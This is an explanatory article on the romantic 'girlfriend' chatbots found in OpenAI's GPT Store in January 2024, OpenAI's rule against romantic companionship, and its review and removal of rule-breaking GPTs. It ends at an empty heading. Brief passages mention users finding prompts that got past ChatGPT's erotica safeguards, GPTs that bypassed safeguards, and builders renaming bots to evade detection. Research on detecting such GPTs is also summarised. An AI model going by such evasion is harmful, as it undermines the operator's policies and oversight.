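# AI girlfriend bots in OpenAI's GPT Store, January 2024

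## The GPT Store and the girlfriend bots found at its launch

On 10 January 2024 OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a public catalogue where paying users could search for and open versions of ChatGPT that other people had configured. The next day Quartz reported that a search for "girlfriend" brought up at least eight chatbots presented as romantic partners. OpenAI's usage policies barred chatbots "dedicated to fostering romantic companionship". Other outlets covered the story within days, several with headlines about girlfriend bots "flooding" the store. The episode is an early, well-documented case of an AI company trying to police chatbots that it hosts but other people write.

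### What a custom GPT is

OpenAI's name for these configured chatbots is GPTs, or custom GPTs. Each one runs on an ordinary OpenAI model, the base model, which at the time was GPT-4. The person or company that sets one up is the builder. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A First Look at GPT Apps*, a ten-month study of the GPT ecosystem, sort what a builder can supply into three parts:

- **Instructions.** These include the GPT's name, description and logo, and above all its system prompt, a text that the model receives before every conversation and that users do not see.
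- **Knowledge.** The builder can upload files for the model to draw on when it answers.
- **Actions.** The builder can switch on web browsing, image generation or the running of Python code, or connect the GPT to an outside service.

The builder can also put conversation starters on the GPT's page, which are ready-made opening messages for a user to click.

A builder might write a system prompt telling the model that it is a devoted girlfriend and should ask about the user's day. When someone opens that GPT and types "hello", the model receives the system prompt followed by the greeting and produces a reply that fits both. The prompt doesn't change the underlying model, so the same GPT-4 may be helping someone else with a spreadsheet at that moment, under a different system prompt or none.

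*Fine-tuning*, the usual way to retrain a model, continues its training on new examples and so changes its weights, the numbers that the model learned in training and that determine its output. *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) compares the two methods and notes that whatever fine-tuning adds is stored in the weights and can be changed only by training again, whereas a system prompt is just text placed in front of the model. A builder can therefore turn a hiking-guide bot into a girlfriend bot by rewriting a few paragraphs, with no coding. Because the prompt doesn't change the weights, whatever restraint OpenAI trained into GPT-4 remains in the girlfriend bot.

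Most GPTs were little more than those paragraphs. Zhang and colleagues examined the 10,000 most popular GPTs in February 2024 and found 7,706 still open to the public. All of these had a system prompt, but only 34% had knowledge files and 2.6% used an outside service. The typical girlfriend bot was probably a name, a picture and about a page of instructions, though nobody seems to have published a breakdown for that group.

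### From announcement to opening

OpenAI announced GPTs on 6 November 2023. Its post *Introducing GPTs* (2023) presented them as versions of ChatGPT that anyone could tailor to a purpose, such as learning board-game rules or teaching children maths, and then share. Axios' *OpenAI creates a market for sharing custom versions of ChatGPT* (2023) reported the same day that the GPT Store would open later that month. OpenAI postponed the launch several times, which TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new AI store is struggling* attributed partly to the company's abrupt dismissal and reinstatement of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

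Builders could already make GPTs and share them by link before the store opened. Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, plotted the creation dates of some 334,000 public GPTs and found that creation peaked just after the November announcement, with a smaller rise shortly before the store opened. According to OpenAI's *Introducing the GPT Store*, users had created more than 3 million GPTs by opening day.

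The store opened first to subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which cost $20 a month, and to the new Team plan. Enterprise customers were to get access later. The store had categories such as writing, education and lifestyle, a leaderboard of popular GPTs, and a first set of featured GPTs that included trail recommendations from AllTrails and a coding tutor from Khan Academy. To get a GPT listed, a builder had to save it for "Everyone" and verify a builder profile by showing a name or a confirmed website. GPTs open only to people with a link were not listed.

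OpenAI also promised a revenue programme, starting in the first quarter of 2024, that would first pay builders in the United States according to how much people used their GPTs. It left the criteria for later, and when Zhao and colleagues published in May, they could still find no clear model for sharing revenue. In principle, paying by engagement favours companion bots, which are generally meant to keep people coming back. But the programme had not begun when the girlfriend bots appeared, and whether any of their builders hoped to make money is unknown.

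### What Quartz found

Michelle Cheng wrote the Quartz article, and a newsletter post, *Romancing the Code*, reproduces its text. Cheng typed "girlfriend" into the store's search bar and found at least eight chatbots. The four Cheng named were "Korean Girlfriend", "Virtual Sweetheart", "Your girlfriend Scarlett" and "Your AI girlfriend, Tsu✨". Clicking on "Virtual Sweetheart" brought up conversation starters, including "What does your dream girl look like?" and an invitation to confide a dark secret.

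The article relied on these names and starters and reported no conversations with the bots. The names and starters are still useful evidence because the rule concerned what a GPT was dedicated to, and a name like "Your girlfriend Scarlett" makes that fairly clear. They don't show how the bots behaved in conversation.

Cheng also cited figures from the analytics firm data.ai as a reason to expect such bots. Of 30 AI chatbot apps that Americans downloaded from Apple's and Google's stores in 2023, seven were AI friends, girlfriends or companions. So there was a market for such apps on phones, though the figures don't cover the GPT Store.

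Later accounts differ on when the article was published and how soon the bots appeared. Cheng wrote that it was "day two" of the store and that the launch had been "yesterday (Jan. 10)", which dates the article to Thursday 11 January. A Guardian column, *Love in the time of ChatGPT*, also places the Quartz headline on a Thursday, and Finance Magnates published a version of the story on 12 January. But The Decoder's *OpenAI struggles to keep virtual romance in check* has users breaking the rules in "two days", and *How Deep is Your Love?* (Čupková, Masure and Pandelakis, 2026) dates the report to two days after the store's debut. "Day two" seems to have become "two days after". A footnote in *How Deep is Your Love?* also misdates the article to September 2024. *OpenAI's Rules Breached* (Rizwan, 2024), an explainer for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, has the bots swarming the store earlier,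 "hours after launch".

When the technology site Futurism looked, some of the romantic bots were older than the store, according to their listed ages. Their builders had made them in the two months between the release of GPTs and the store's opening. All these accounts are therefore at least partly wrong to suggest that builders rushed into the new store and broke its rules overnight. For the older bots, the opening meant that strangers could now find them with a one-word search.

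### New searches and retellings

Much of the coverage that followed added nothing to Quartz's evidence, so fewer people had checked the store than the number of headlines that week suggested. Business Insider's *OpenAI's GPT Store is being flooded by AI girlfriend bots* (2024), published on 15 January, credited the search to Quartz and repeated the same four names. The Finance Magnates and Decoder articles were also retellings, though The Decoder included its own screenshot of the store.

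The Guardian's columnist found about eight girlfriend bots, including two that Cheng had not named, "Judy" and "Secret Girlfriend Sua", and quoted the description on Scarlett's page, "Your devoted girlfriend, always eager to please you in every way imaginable". The columnist also noted male versions, such as "Boyfriend Ben", a "caring virtual boyfriend with a flair for emojis". On 14 January, DailyAI's *The ChatGPT store sees proliferation of prohibited AI “girlfriends”* (2024) likewise mentioned boyfriends and named another bot, "Mean girlfriend". DailyAI judged the bots mostly benign, as they asked how the user's day had been and talked about love in stereotypically feminine language. Rizwan's explainer of 16 January relied on Quartz for the story but named more bots, including "Bossy girlfriend" and "Your ex-girlfriend Jessica".

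Mashable searched for "sweetheart" about four days after Quartz's search. TechRadar reported that this search also produced many results, although some hits had disappeared between the two searches. When TechRadar's own writer tried to search the store a week after the launch, they could not find a search bar. The writer instead found "plenty of options" for "girlfriend" on GPTStore.ai, an unofficial index. That shows what the index had collected, but is weaker evidence of what the official store was still displaying.

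Futurism used the widest set of search terms. In *OpenAI Failing to Destroy Contraband AI Girlfriends Flooding GPT Store*, Al-Sibai searched for "girlfriend", "romantic" and "horny". After OpenAI had told the site that it removes violating GPTs as it sees them, Al-Sibai still found listed bots that appeared to be prohibited, including "Alex, my boyfriend".

Unlike most of the other outlets, Gizmodo reported an actual exchange with a bot. Its writer opened "Your girlfriend Tiffany", which used the word "honey" and asked about the writer's day. When asked whether the two were dating, the bot responded: "Yeah, honey, we're in this sweet little virtual vibe together!" This was one short chat with one bot, but it shows a girlfriend GPT staying in the role its name advertised. Gizmodo's account of the background is less reliable. It describes a store so full of AI girlfriends that OpenAI "promptly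 banned" them, but the ban came first. Bai (2024), in *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, dates the new policies to 10 January, the day the store opened.

### Was the store "flooded"?

Only the Guardian's columnist objected to the word, calling it "a little bit of an exaggeration" and suggesting "moderate smattering" instead.

The eight bots were about one in 42,000 public GPTs, based on the 334,348 that Zhao and colleagues analysed, the newest of them from 20 January. That is a better total for January than 3 million, which would make the bots one in 375,000 but counts every GPT that users had created, including many private ones. Finance Magnates misread the larger figure when it described all 3 million as "already populating the aisles". In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that even the largest unofficial index held only 798,000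 GPTs in late March 2024, and they suggest that private GPTs explain the gap.

Eight is also too low. It was the number of results Quartz saw for one word on one day, and Cheng wrote "at least". The Quartz, Guardian, DailyAI, BOOM and Gizmodo pieces together name eleven different girlfriend bots, not counting boyfriend bots. The real number could have been far higher, because the store offered no way to list everything in it. Zhao and colleagues describe a keyword search that revealed only 12 more GPTs at a time. But even if the search missed 99 out of every 100 and the store held 800 girlfriend bots, they would have been about one in 400 of the public GPTs, too small a share to say they were "flooding" the store.

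A keyword search also misses companion bots whose builders avoided the obvious words. The Malaysian site SAYS reported that builders were already using names like "sweetheart" to escape notice. Other results may not be companions. Futurism's search for "horny" returned "Horny widow", described on its page as a flirtatious widow "skilled in comedy and seduction literature". Judging from the listing alone, it might be a sexual companion, a joke, or a writing aid. The results don't show how the store ranked them or what OpenAI had already filtered out.

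The search shows that the bots existed and that any subscriber could find several by typing the obvious word, "girlfriend". To someone who did, the store may well have seemed flooded with them, though someone browsing the leaderboard for a coding tutor might never have seen one.

The number of listings is a poor guide to how much people used the bots, because use of the store was extremely uneven. Only 28.5% of the GPTs in Zhao and colleagues' collection had drawn more than ten conversations, and Zhang and colleagues found that the top 1% of GPTs accounted for 90% of daily interactions. Eight girlfriend bots could have had a few dozen users between them, or one could have had tens of thousands. Quartz, the Guardian column and Futurism gave no conversation counts for the bots they named.

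## The rule against romantic companionship

The girlfriend bots broke the rule against romantic companionship in OpenAI's usage policies, its published rules on what its products may be used for. A user of OpenAI's developer forum quoted the relevant sentence in a thread titled *Is it against the rules to create an AI girlfriends app?*: "We also don't allow GPTs dedicated to fostering romantic companionship or performing regulated activities." The romance rule dates from 10 January 2024, when OpenAI rewrote its policies for the opening of the store.

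### The policies of January 2024

The rewrite sorted OpenAI's prohibitions into three lists. The first applied to all products and mostly restated older restrictions with new examples. The second was for developers using the API, which lets a company's own software send text to an OpenAI model and get a reply. The third was for people building GPTs.

According to Bai's summary, the new rules barred asking users for sensitive identifiers, acting on their behalf without authorisation, using other people's content without permission, misrepresenting what a GPT was for, and aiming a GPT at children under 13. Bai describes these as rules for "GPT API users", combining two of the lists, but the penalties and several of the rules only make sense for GPTs. A builder who broke the rules risked a warning, limits on sharing the GPT, or exclusion from the store and from earning money there.

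It is less clear whether the romance rule covered every shared GPT or only those in the store. The difference mattered for GPTs shared only by link, which OpenAI left out of the store. Bai lists the rule among the store's restrictions, next to bans on profanity in names and graphic violence in logos. BOOM also quotes it right after the store's ban on profane names and violent content. But *Towards Safer Chatbots* (2025), a study of whether custom GPTs comply with OpenAI's policies, places it under "Building with ChatGPT", the heading for GPTs in general.

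These accounts are compatible if the store's rules were part of that larger section. The word "also" supports this reading, since the sentence before it was about what could not appear in the store. The rule therefore probably covered only store listings, which would have let a builder send a girlfriend GPT to friends by link. But the sentence alone has no such limit, so a builder who saw it quoted in a news story could reasonably have thought it banned all girlfriend GPTs.

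The other half of the sentence, on "regulated activities", was vaguer. Cheng wrote in the Quartz article, which *Romancing the Code* reproduces, that it was unclear what the term meant. It plausibly included legal and medical advice, since *Towards Safer Chatbots* lists both among the things GPTs were not allowed to provide.

### What "dedicated to fostering" covers

"Dedicated to" concerns what a GPT is for, so one flirtatious reply doesn't make a GPT dedicated to romance. A girlfriend bot still has that purpose when it helps with something else, such as a tax return. "Fostering" suggests encouraging a relationship rather than only talking about one.

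A girlfriend bot in the GPT Store would have broken the rule against romantic companionship even if it wasn't sexual. Another user in the forum thread suggested that a girlfriend app could probably get around the rules if it was "SFW" (safe for work, meaning not sexual). That might be true of an app built on the API, because the thread quotes the API rules as barring "sexually explicit or suggestive content". Al-Sibai took that ban to apply to GPTs too.

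The rule is easiest to apply to a GPT named as a girlfriend, like "Your girlfriend Scarlett", but even names can be misleading. "Your ex-girlfriend Jessica", which BOOM listed, could have been a girlfriend bot with a twist or a joke about arguing with an ex.

The forum user also asked about a dating coach. A GPT that suggests first-date questions or rewrites a dating profile was almost certainly allowed. The rule's literal wording covers a dating coach, which is dedicated to fostering romantic companionship, but that companionship is between two people, and OpenAI can hardly have meant to ban that. It is less clear whether the rule allowed a coach that also plays the date so that the user can practise, if the user keeps coming back for the date and ignores the coaching.

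A GPT that writes romance fiction is similarly safe as long as it writes about other people. If the user and the GPT play the lovers in a story that continues for weeks, the fiction starts to look a lot like companionship. The rule has no test for when that happens, so a reviewer would have to decide whether the GPT was mainly providing a story or a relationship, and some users may not distinguish between the two themselves.

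The rule is hardest to apply to a general character who flirts when asked. Suppose a GPT plays a ship's captain who talks about storms and navigation, and who will flirt if the user starts it. The wording seems to allow this, since romance isn't the captain's purpose. But another builder could publish a captain with the same name, picture and description, and a system prompt telling it to steer every conversation towards a love affair. That GPT breaks the rule, but its store page looks identical to the first one's. To tell them apart, a reviewer would need to read the system prompt or talk to both captains for a while. If the first captain became popular purely for flirting, the word "dedicated" suggests that it should still be judged by its builder's design and not by how people use it, but this is an interpretation, and the wording is not conclusive.

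### What the rule left alone

The romance rule named only GPTs. The API rules quoted in the forum thread restricted sexual content and did not mention romance, so a company could apparently run a chaste companion app on an OpenAI model, under its own brand and with its own subscribers. The same persona, in the store, would have been banned. (The forum's users mostly advised the person asking to use another company's model anyway.)

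The rule also didn't stop people from privately asking ChatGPT to act as a partner. *She Is in Love With ChatGPT* (Hill, 2025), a New York Times article, describes the best-known example, a 28-year-old nursing student who went by the name Ayrin. In the summer of 2024, Ayrin used ChatGPT's personalisation settings to tell it to respond as her boyfriend and to be "dominant, possessive and protective". The chatbot named itself Leo. She was soon spending more than 20 hours a week with it, and 56 hours in one week, while her husband lived thousands of miles away.

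Leo was technically similar to a girlfriend GPT, but Ayrin wrote the description for her own use, and strangers could not find Leo by searching the GPT Store. Her sessions with Leo felt to her like the online fan-fiction communities she had taken part in, which shows how easily interactive fiction can turn into companionship.

OpenAI had trained its models not to produce erotica, and orange warnings appeared during Ayrin's sexually explicit chats with the bot, but she found prompts that worked and ignored the warnings. Members of a Reddit group with more than 50,000 users told one another that OpenAI banned people only after red warnings and an email, most often over sexualised discussion of minors. This account of enforcement came from users, not OpenAI. Ayrin kept her account and later paid $200 a month for a plan with fewer limits.

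The rule did not depend on how attached users were. It covered a girlfriend GPT that a few curious people opened once, but not the 56 hours Ayrin spent with ChatGPT in one week.

### Why ban them?

OpenAI seems never to have explained the romance rule. Its statement to Futurism in January 2024 covered only enforcement. When Hill asked a year later about people forming romantic attachments to ChatGPT, a spokeswoman said that the company was paying attention to such interactions as it shaped the chatbot's behaviour. She added that OpenAI had instructed the chatbot not to engage in erotic behaviour. Neither answer explains why the store banned non-sexual girlfriend bots. Judging by the neighbouring rules on swearing and gore, OpenAI may simply have wanted a store that would not embarrass anyone.

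The most obvious argument for the rule, and a better one than embarrassment, is that users can become dependent. Leo could hold only about a week of conversation, roughly 30,000 words, before Ayrin had to start again with a version that had forgotten the details. She grieved each time as if after a breakup, and by January 2025 she was on version 20. She also worried that she was giving ChatGPT emotional resources that belonged to her husband. Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, told Hill that people who get used to endless empathy might come to value their real friendships less and end up lonelier. Companies also have a reason to encourage attachment because it keeps people paying, and OpenAI's planned revenue programme would have given builders the same reason.

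Minors are a separate worry. Marianne Brandon, a sex therapist whom Hill interviewed, takes adults' relationships with chatbots seriously and has suggested that some patients experiment with chatbots, but she advises against such relationships for adolescents. She pointed to a boy in Florida who died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. The case is a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish how often such bots do harm or what part the chatbot played in his death. The GPT rules already barred builders from targeting children under 13, but that ban didn't cover teenagers.

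There is less evidence for the argument about gender roles. The Guardian column *Love in the time of ChatGPT* cited a 2019 Unesco report which found that female-voiced assistants such as Siri and Alexa reinforce the idea of women as "obliging, docile and eager-to-please helpers". The columnist's suggestion that a devoted AI girlfriend would do the same is plausible, but it is a guess, because the report was about voice assistants.

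Intimate data is a more concrete concern. *The Governance of Intimacy* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines the privacy policies and terms of service of six romantic AI platforms, three Western and three Chinese. All six reserved the right to use what users wrote to train or improve their systems, and only three offered a way to refuse. Nomi's terms also allowed the company to use that content in a sale of the business. These findings apply less directly to GPTs. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, builders cannot see individual conversations, although a GPT connected to an outside service may send parts of them there. OpenAI may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but this also applied to Ayrin's chats.

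The Decoder, however, wrote in its report on the girlfriend bots that virtual companions are "not a bad thing per se". Noam Shazeer, a founder of Character.AI, said in 2023 that he hoped it would help millions of lonely people, though as a founder he had an interest in saying so. Inzlicht had more useful evidence from a study in which ChatGPT's responses were more compassionate than those of crisis-line workers. He thought that a relationship with an AI companion could be beneficial, but that the long-term effects needed study. Some of Ayrin's friends thought that Leo had been good for her. Her husband wasn't bothered and compared the relationship to reading an erotic novel.

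Ayrin eventually left Leo, though she had said she could not imagine the attachment ending. The Star's *She fell in love with ChatGPT. Then she ghosted it* (2026) reports that Ayrin, who had founded a Reddit community for people with AI boyfriends, had found something more fulfilling. Her story shows that such an attachment can end, but one case can't settle the argument.

The case against a blanket ban seems stronger for adults than for teenagers. If the rule was meant to prevent dependence, it was also poorly suited to that purpose, because it did nothing about heavy use of ChatGPT itself. It did more to stop builders from using OpenAI's name to advertise romantic partners to strangers, some of whom might be young or lonely. That purpose is narrower but reasonable for a store.

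### What became of the rule

OpenAI's general *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, no longer have a clause on romantic companionship. OpenAI almost certainly removed the rule on 29 October 2025, when it replaced its separate lists with a single set of policies for all products. A later removal is unlikely, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists the changes in the latest revision and doesn't include romance. OpenAI's changelog for the 2025 merger doesn't mention romance either. OpenAI may have changed its mind about girlfriend bots, or it may have dropped a line about the store while consolidating its policies.

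The terms for GPT builders no longer include the rule in any form. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) require GPTs to follow the usage policies, and OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* adds checks before publication but no ban on romance. A girlfriend GPT could still break OpenAI's rules against sexual role-play involving minors, exposing minors to sexual content, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, or using a real person's likeness without consent in ways that could be mistaken for authentic. The service terms also let OpenAI remove any GPT at any time, for any reason.

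OpenAI had been relaxing its rules for adults. *ChatGPT Is Relaxing Its Rules Around Sexual Content* (Becher, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the company would soon let verified adults have sexual conversations with ChatGPT. The current usage policies don't show whether it has done so. They bar sexual content that involves minors or lacks consent, but don't address consensual role-play between an adult and the chatbot. They don't prohibit ordinary, non-sexual romantic role-play by adults.

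The GPT Store is about to close. By August 2026 OpenAI had stopped people with personal accounts from creating or publishing GPTs, according to a help article quoted in the forum post *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026). It ended new creation for most Enterprise customers on 26 October. Users can still browse and use existing GPTs, but the standard retirement date is 11 December 2026. Some workspaces have until 28 February 2027, according to OpenAI's *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*. França (2026), in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados*, reports that the retirement covers free, Plus and Enterprise plans. But the detailed dates in OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* are for Enterprise, so GPTs made on personal accounts, probably including most of the girlfriend bots, may not all disappear on the same day.

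OpenAI is moving builders to plugins, which bundle instructions, reference files and connected apps. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* have no romance rule, but every plugin in the public directory must suit a general audience that includes users aged 13 to 17, and OpenAI does not yet support plugins for adults only. Plugins should also do something that ChatGPT can't already do. A plugin called "Your girlfriend Scarlett" would probably fail both requirements.

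## How OpenAI reviewed and removed GPTs

OpenAI enforced the romance rule and its other rules for GPTs through what it called a "new review system" that combined automated checks, human reviewers and user reports. It described the system only in short statements and help pages, and seems never to have published how many GPTs it reviewed, rejected or removed. Most evidence about removals comes from journalists, researchers and builders whose GPTs disappeared.

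### Getting into the store

On 4 January 2024 OpenAI emailed builders instructions for listing a GPT, which Search Engine Roundtable's *OpenAI GPT Store Launch Opens Next Week* (2024) reproduces. Builders had to verify their profile, make the GPT public and review the updated policies. Verification identified the builder but did not check the GPT. According to OpenAI's current help page on publishing, it can involve billing details or proof of owning a web domain, which the builder of a girlfriend bot can supply as easily as anyone else.

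Sources differ on whether OpenAI reviewed a GPT before it appeared in the store. The launch post mentions human and automated review without giving the order. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT Store, Pioneering a Marketplace for Custom Chatbots*, an OpenAI spokesperson said that AI models first screened each GPT against the policies. The spokesperson said reviewers at outside companies, which already did customer support and compliance work for OpenAI, then checked the GPT before it became public. *Towards Safer Chatbots* also describes automated and manual review before publication.

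Builders seem to have been unsure whether OpenAI reviewed GPTs before adding them to the store. In the forum thread *ChatGPT Store submission vs. Public GPTs*, one builder asked how long approval took. Another replied that anything published to everyone was in the store, and that there was "no specific approval process that I know of". A third then pointed to OpenAI's announcement of a review system.

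OpenAI probably used an automated check at publication and had people review only some GPTs, often later. *GPTRACKER*, a study of rule-breaking GPTs in the store by Shen, Shen and colleagues, found a builder who had created 97 of them in four hours on 11 January 2024. All 97 were for making AI-written text pass as human. If people had reviewed each one before listing, they would have approved nearly the same forbidden product 97 times. A reviewer who knew the romance rule would also have been unlikely to approve a GPT named "Your girlfriend Scarlett".

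OpenAI's current help page mentions only that a GPT "may be checked automatically" before wider sharing. The page describes the system in 2026, which may differ from the one in place in January 2024.

Users mostly had to search the store to find a GPT. Shen and colleagues note that the home page showed only about 200 featured or trending GPTs. The builder who had asked about approval could find their own GPT by searching, but not on its category page, and guessed that the page might be curated.

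### Reports, removals and appeals

After a GPT was listed, OpenAI could learn of it through an automated scan or a user's report, which people can file inside ChatGPT. In its transparency report for 2024 under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI wrote that it ran a specially trained version of its Moderation API, a tool that screens text for harmful content, on GPTs. OpenAI has not disclosed whether this version screened for romance. A filter for sexual or violent text would not flag a girlfriend bot that only asks about the user's day.

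According to the same report, OpenAI could restrict a GPT to its creator, remove it from the store, or keep it off the store's home page. OpenAI had threatened builders with similar penalties in its January policy.

In the forum thread *My GPT*, one builder described how their exercise and nutrition GPT disappeared from the store in January 2024, with the option to publish to everyone greyed out. Despite the "quick fix" promised in the notice, changing the name and description didn't help. The builder suspected a false report by a competitor, while other users suspected the rule against tailored health advice. The builder had no way to appeal until 27 January, when a button appeared a few hours after they had reached someone at OpenAI directly. OpenAI restored the GPT within two hours of the appeal.

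According to *My GPT "Sprite Me Baby" was taken down*, the builder of "Sprite Me Baby", a GPT that drew objects as video game sprites, learned by email that it was going private for violating OpenAI's terms. Someone guessed that the word "baby" was to blame. Support kept sending the builder the same general question about every four days until the appeal option became available.

Other builders reported a wave of unexplained delistings in *Custom GPT's under review because of violaions*, including that of a GPT that answered every question with only "True" or "False". A reply, apparently from OpenAI's staff, promised to investigate the alert, which disappeared for some builders after an update. In *Who can an established builder contact with issues?*, the builder of Prompt Perfect, a GPT with a long record in the store, reported losing its listing under "Usage policies" after six months without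 having changed anything.

People whose GPTs passed review had no reason to start a thread, so these complaints can't show how often OpenAI made mistakes. Some of the GPTs, such as one called "Finance Counselor", also came close to breaking real rules. But a sprite generator poses little risk, and one went private at roughly the same time as OpenAI's review was missing bots that broke the rules and had "girlfriend" in their names.

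Builders can now appeal through a link in the notification email or a web form, and OpenAI emails the result. Until then, the builder may still be able to use the GPT privately but can't edit or share it. Under the heading for denied appeals, OpenAI's help page repeats the paragraph about approved ones, so it doesn't explain what a builder can do after a denial.

### The girlfriend bots after Quartz's article

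In OpenAI's public response to the girlfriend bots, a spokesperson told Futurism's Al-Sibai that the company had "automatic and manual systems" for enforcing its policies and was working to make enforcement "more robust". The spokesperson did not name any bots or say how many, if any, OpenAI had removed.

Al-Sibai kept coming across a bot called "Nadia, my girlfriend", whose description began "I love you". The store listed it as two months old, so its builder had made it well before the store opened. Al-Sibai asked OpenAI about Nadia and "Alex, my boyfriend", a bot by the same builder, and whether some exemption covered them, but reported no answer. Nadia is hard for OpenAI to explain, because its name alone should have been enough for an automated check or a human reviewer to find it.

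TechRadar noticed that some hits had disappeared between Quartz's search and Mashable's, so other girlfriend bots may have gone too. But Mashable searched for "sweetheart" instead of "girlfriend", which could explain the difference. If a bot did disappear, its builder might have deleted it, made it private or renamed it, as some builders were doing. TechRadar also could not find a search bar in the store and took this as a sign that OpenAI was getting the situation under control, but Al-Sibai could still search the store that month. OpenAI probably removed some girlfriend bots that week, given its statement and the press attention, but nobody has shown which ones.

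OpenAI acted much more decisively that month against a chatbot outside the store. The Decoder's *OpenAI GPT Store has a problem with political chatbots and spam* (2024) describes Dean.Bot, which imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic candidate for US president. A political action committee supporting Phillips had hired the startup Delphi to build it on OpenAI's models. OpenAI cut off Delphi's API access, saying the startup had knowingly broken its rules against political campaigning and impersonating people without consent. Delphi then took the bot offline.

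The store still offered several chatbots imitating Donald Trump. One of them, "Talk with Donald - 2024", was gone by 29 January, but The Decoder could not determine whether OpenAI or the builder had removed it. Similar bots stayed up, and new ones appeared in February. OpenAI had promised to protect that year's elections from AI manipulation, but it was probably easier to act against Delphi, a single known company with a customer account, than to find every Trump bot in the store.

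### When journalists sent examples

TechCrunch surveyed the store in March 2024 and found many more apparent violations. *GPT Store Shows Lax Moderation*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes GPTs that imitated trademarked characters and real people, and others that promised to disguise AI-written text. One of these, Humanizer Pro, ranked second in the store's writing category. Some GPTs also bypassed ChatGPT's safeguards when TechCrunch tried them, but no longer did by the time of the summary. The OECD's *OpenAI's GPT Store Flooded with Copyright-Infringing and Policy-Violating Chatbots* (2024), an entry in its AI incident monitor, attributes the problem to "malfunction or inadequate use controls".

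After repeated questions from The Decoder about the political bots, OpenAI responded that month by pointing to the review system it had announced in January and to users' ability to report GPTs. It did not explain why the system had missed those bots.

In September 2024, according to *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice*, Gizmodo reporters sent OpenAI a list of more than 100 GPTs that appeared to break the rules, including the romance rule. The porn generators, deepfake makers and sports-betting bots then disappeared from the store, and OpenAI told Gizmodo that it had "taken action against those that violate our policies". Many cheating tools and medical advisers remained, some on the store's home page. Gizmodo did not report what happened to the romantic bots.

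### The largest removal on record

The best evidence on removals comes from Shen and colleagues, most of whom work at CISPA, a German research centre for information security. Their tool, GPTracker, searched the store for each of the 10,000 most common English words and recorded the GPTs that came up. It repeated this about every two weeks from 26 March to 23 October 2024 and collected 755,297 GPTs in total.

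The researchers then looked for GPTs whose name, description or conversation starters openly broke OpenAI's rules. The language model GPT-4o mini gave each GPT a risk score for every type of violation. Two of the researchers checked the 3,166 GPTs with high scores by hand and counted one as misused only if both agreed. They found 2,051 misused GPTs from 1,634 builders, or about one in 370 of the GPTs collected. The true share was probably higher, because the method could not catch GPTs whose listings looked innocent.

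| Type of violation | Misused GPTs |
|---|---:|
| Illegal activity | 710 |
| Fraud | 544 |
| Economic harm, such as gambling | 338 |
| Pornography | 174 |
| Physical harm | 156 |
| Malware | 148 |
| Hate speech | 123 |
| Privacy violation | 50 |
| Political lobbying | 26 |
| Government decisions | 8 |

The numbers add up to more than 2,051 because some GPTs fell into several categories. None of the categories covers romantic companionship. "Girlfriend" was among the most characteristic words in the pornography group, so that group probably included some sexual girlfriend bots. A non-sexual one like those DailyAI described would not have counted as misused.

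On 11 September 2024 the researchers reported the 1,804 misused GPTs they had found so far. By 25 September, 1,316 (73%) were gone. This was the largest removal of misused GPTs in their data, and more disappeared gradually over the following weeks. The paper's claim to have helped take down "thousands" is exaggerated, since the whole list had fewer than 2,000 entries. The researchers reported another 247 on 12 November and had not received a response when they submitted the paper two days later.

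OpenAI almost certainly acted on the researchers' list, although GPTracker, like TechRadar, could not tell who had removed a GPT. It recorded a removal when a GPT was available in one round and unavailable in the next, which would also happen if the builder made it private. But removals had been steady before the spike, and it is very unlikely that the builders of 1,316 reported GPTs all withdrew them in the same fortnight by coincidence. Gizmodo's list had only a little over 100 entries, so it can't explain the spike unless OpenAI used it to find many more GPTs.

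OpenAI's review system had left all 1,804 GPTs in the store even though their purpose was visible on their pages. Most were gone within two weeks after somebody gave OpenAI a list. OpenAI could evidently remove GPTs in bulk, but it had lacked either a good way to find them or enough interest in looking.

Few builders seem to have made another misused GPT after losing one. Shen and colleagues found five who did. One lost a GPT around 31 July and had created a similar one by 3 August. These cases were not necessarily connected to the September removal, and the count would miss anyone who came back under another account.

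### Why another team got seven removals

*Towards Safer Chatbots* tested GPTs by talking to them. The team emailed OpenAI its evidence, including example conversations. OpenAI replied five days later, expressed interest, and directed the team to a public form that required a separate report for each GPT. Two weeks later, seven of the reported GPTs were gone. They included GPTs for simulating romantic partners, giving sexual guidance to teenagers, academic cheating and hacking.

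The paper does not give the number of GPTs in the email. If the email covered all 459 GPTs that the tests had flagged, OpenAI removed 1.5% of them, compared with 73% of those on GPTracker's list. The researchers called the form unfeasible at that scale. At two minutes each, 459 forms would take about 15 hours, which is possible but strange to ask of people who have already sent the evidence.

The seriousness of the violations is a better explanation for the different outcomes than the number of GPTs, which can't be the reason because OpenAI dealt with a list of 1,804. GPTracker's list included malware, fraud and pornography, while the other team had tested romantic, academic and cybersecurity GPTs. In response to Gizmodo, OpenAI likewise removed pornography and betting bots but left cheating tools up. GPTracker's fraud group complicates this explanation because it contained many tools for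 disguising AI-written text, which are similar to those cheating tools. But 488 of the reported GPTs were still up on 25 September, and many of them could have been from the fraud group.

The kind of evidence probably mattered too. A reviewer could confirm most of GPTracker's cases by reading a store page. The other team's evidence was replies to test questions, so a reviewer had to decide whether a bad reply made the whole GPT a violation. But bots that call themselves girlfriends are as easy to confirm from the page as malware tools, so for them low priority seems a likelier reason than the kind of evidence.

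OpenAI's response may also have depended on who read the email and when. OpenAI sent Shen and colleagues acknowledgements and then removed GPTs en masse, but their report arrived in the same month as Gizmodo's questions, when OpenAI had an extra reason to clean up the store. With only two disclosures to compare, chance is hard to rule out.

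## Tests of whether romantic GPTs followed the rule

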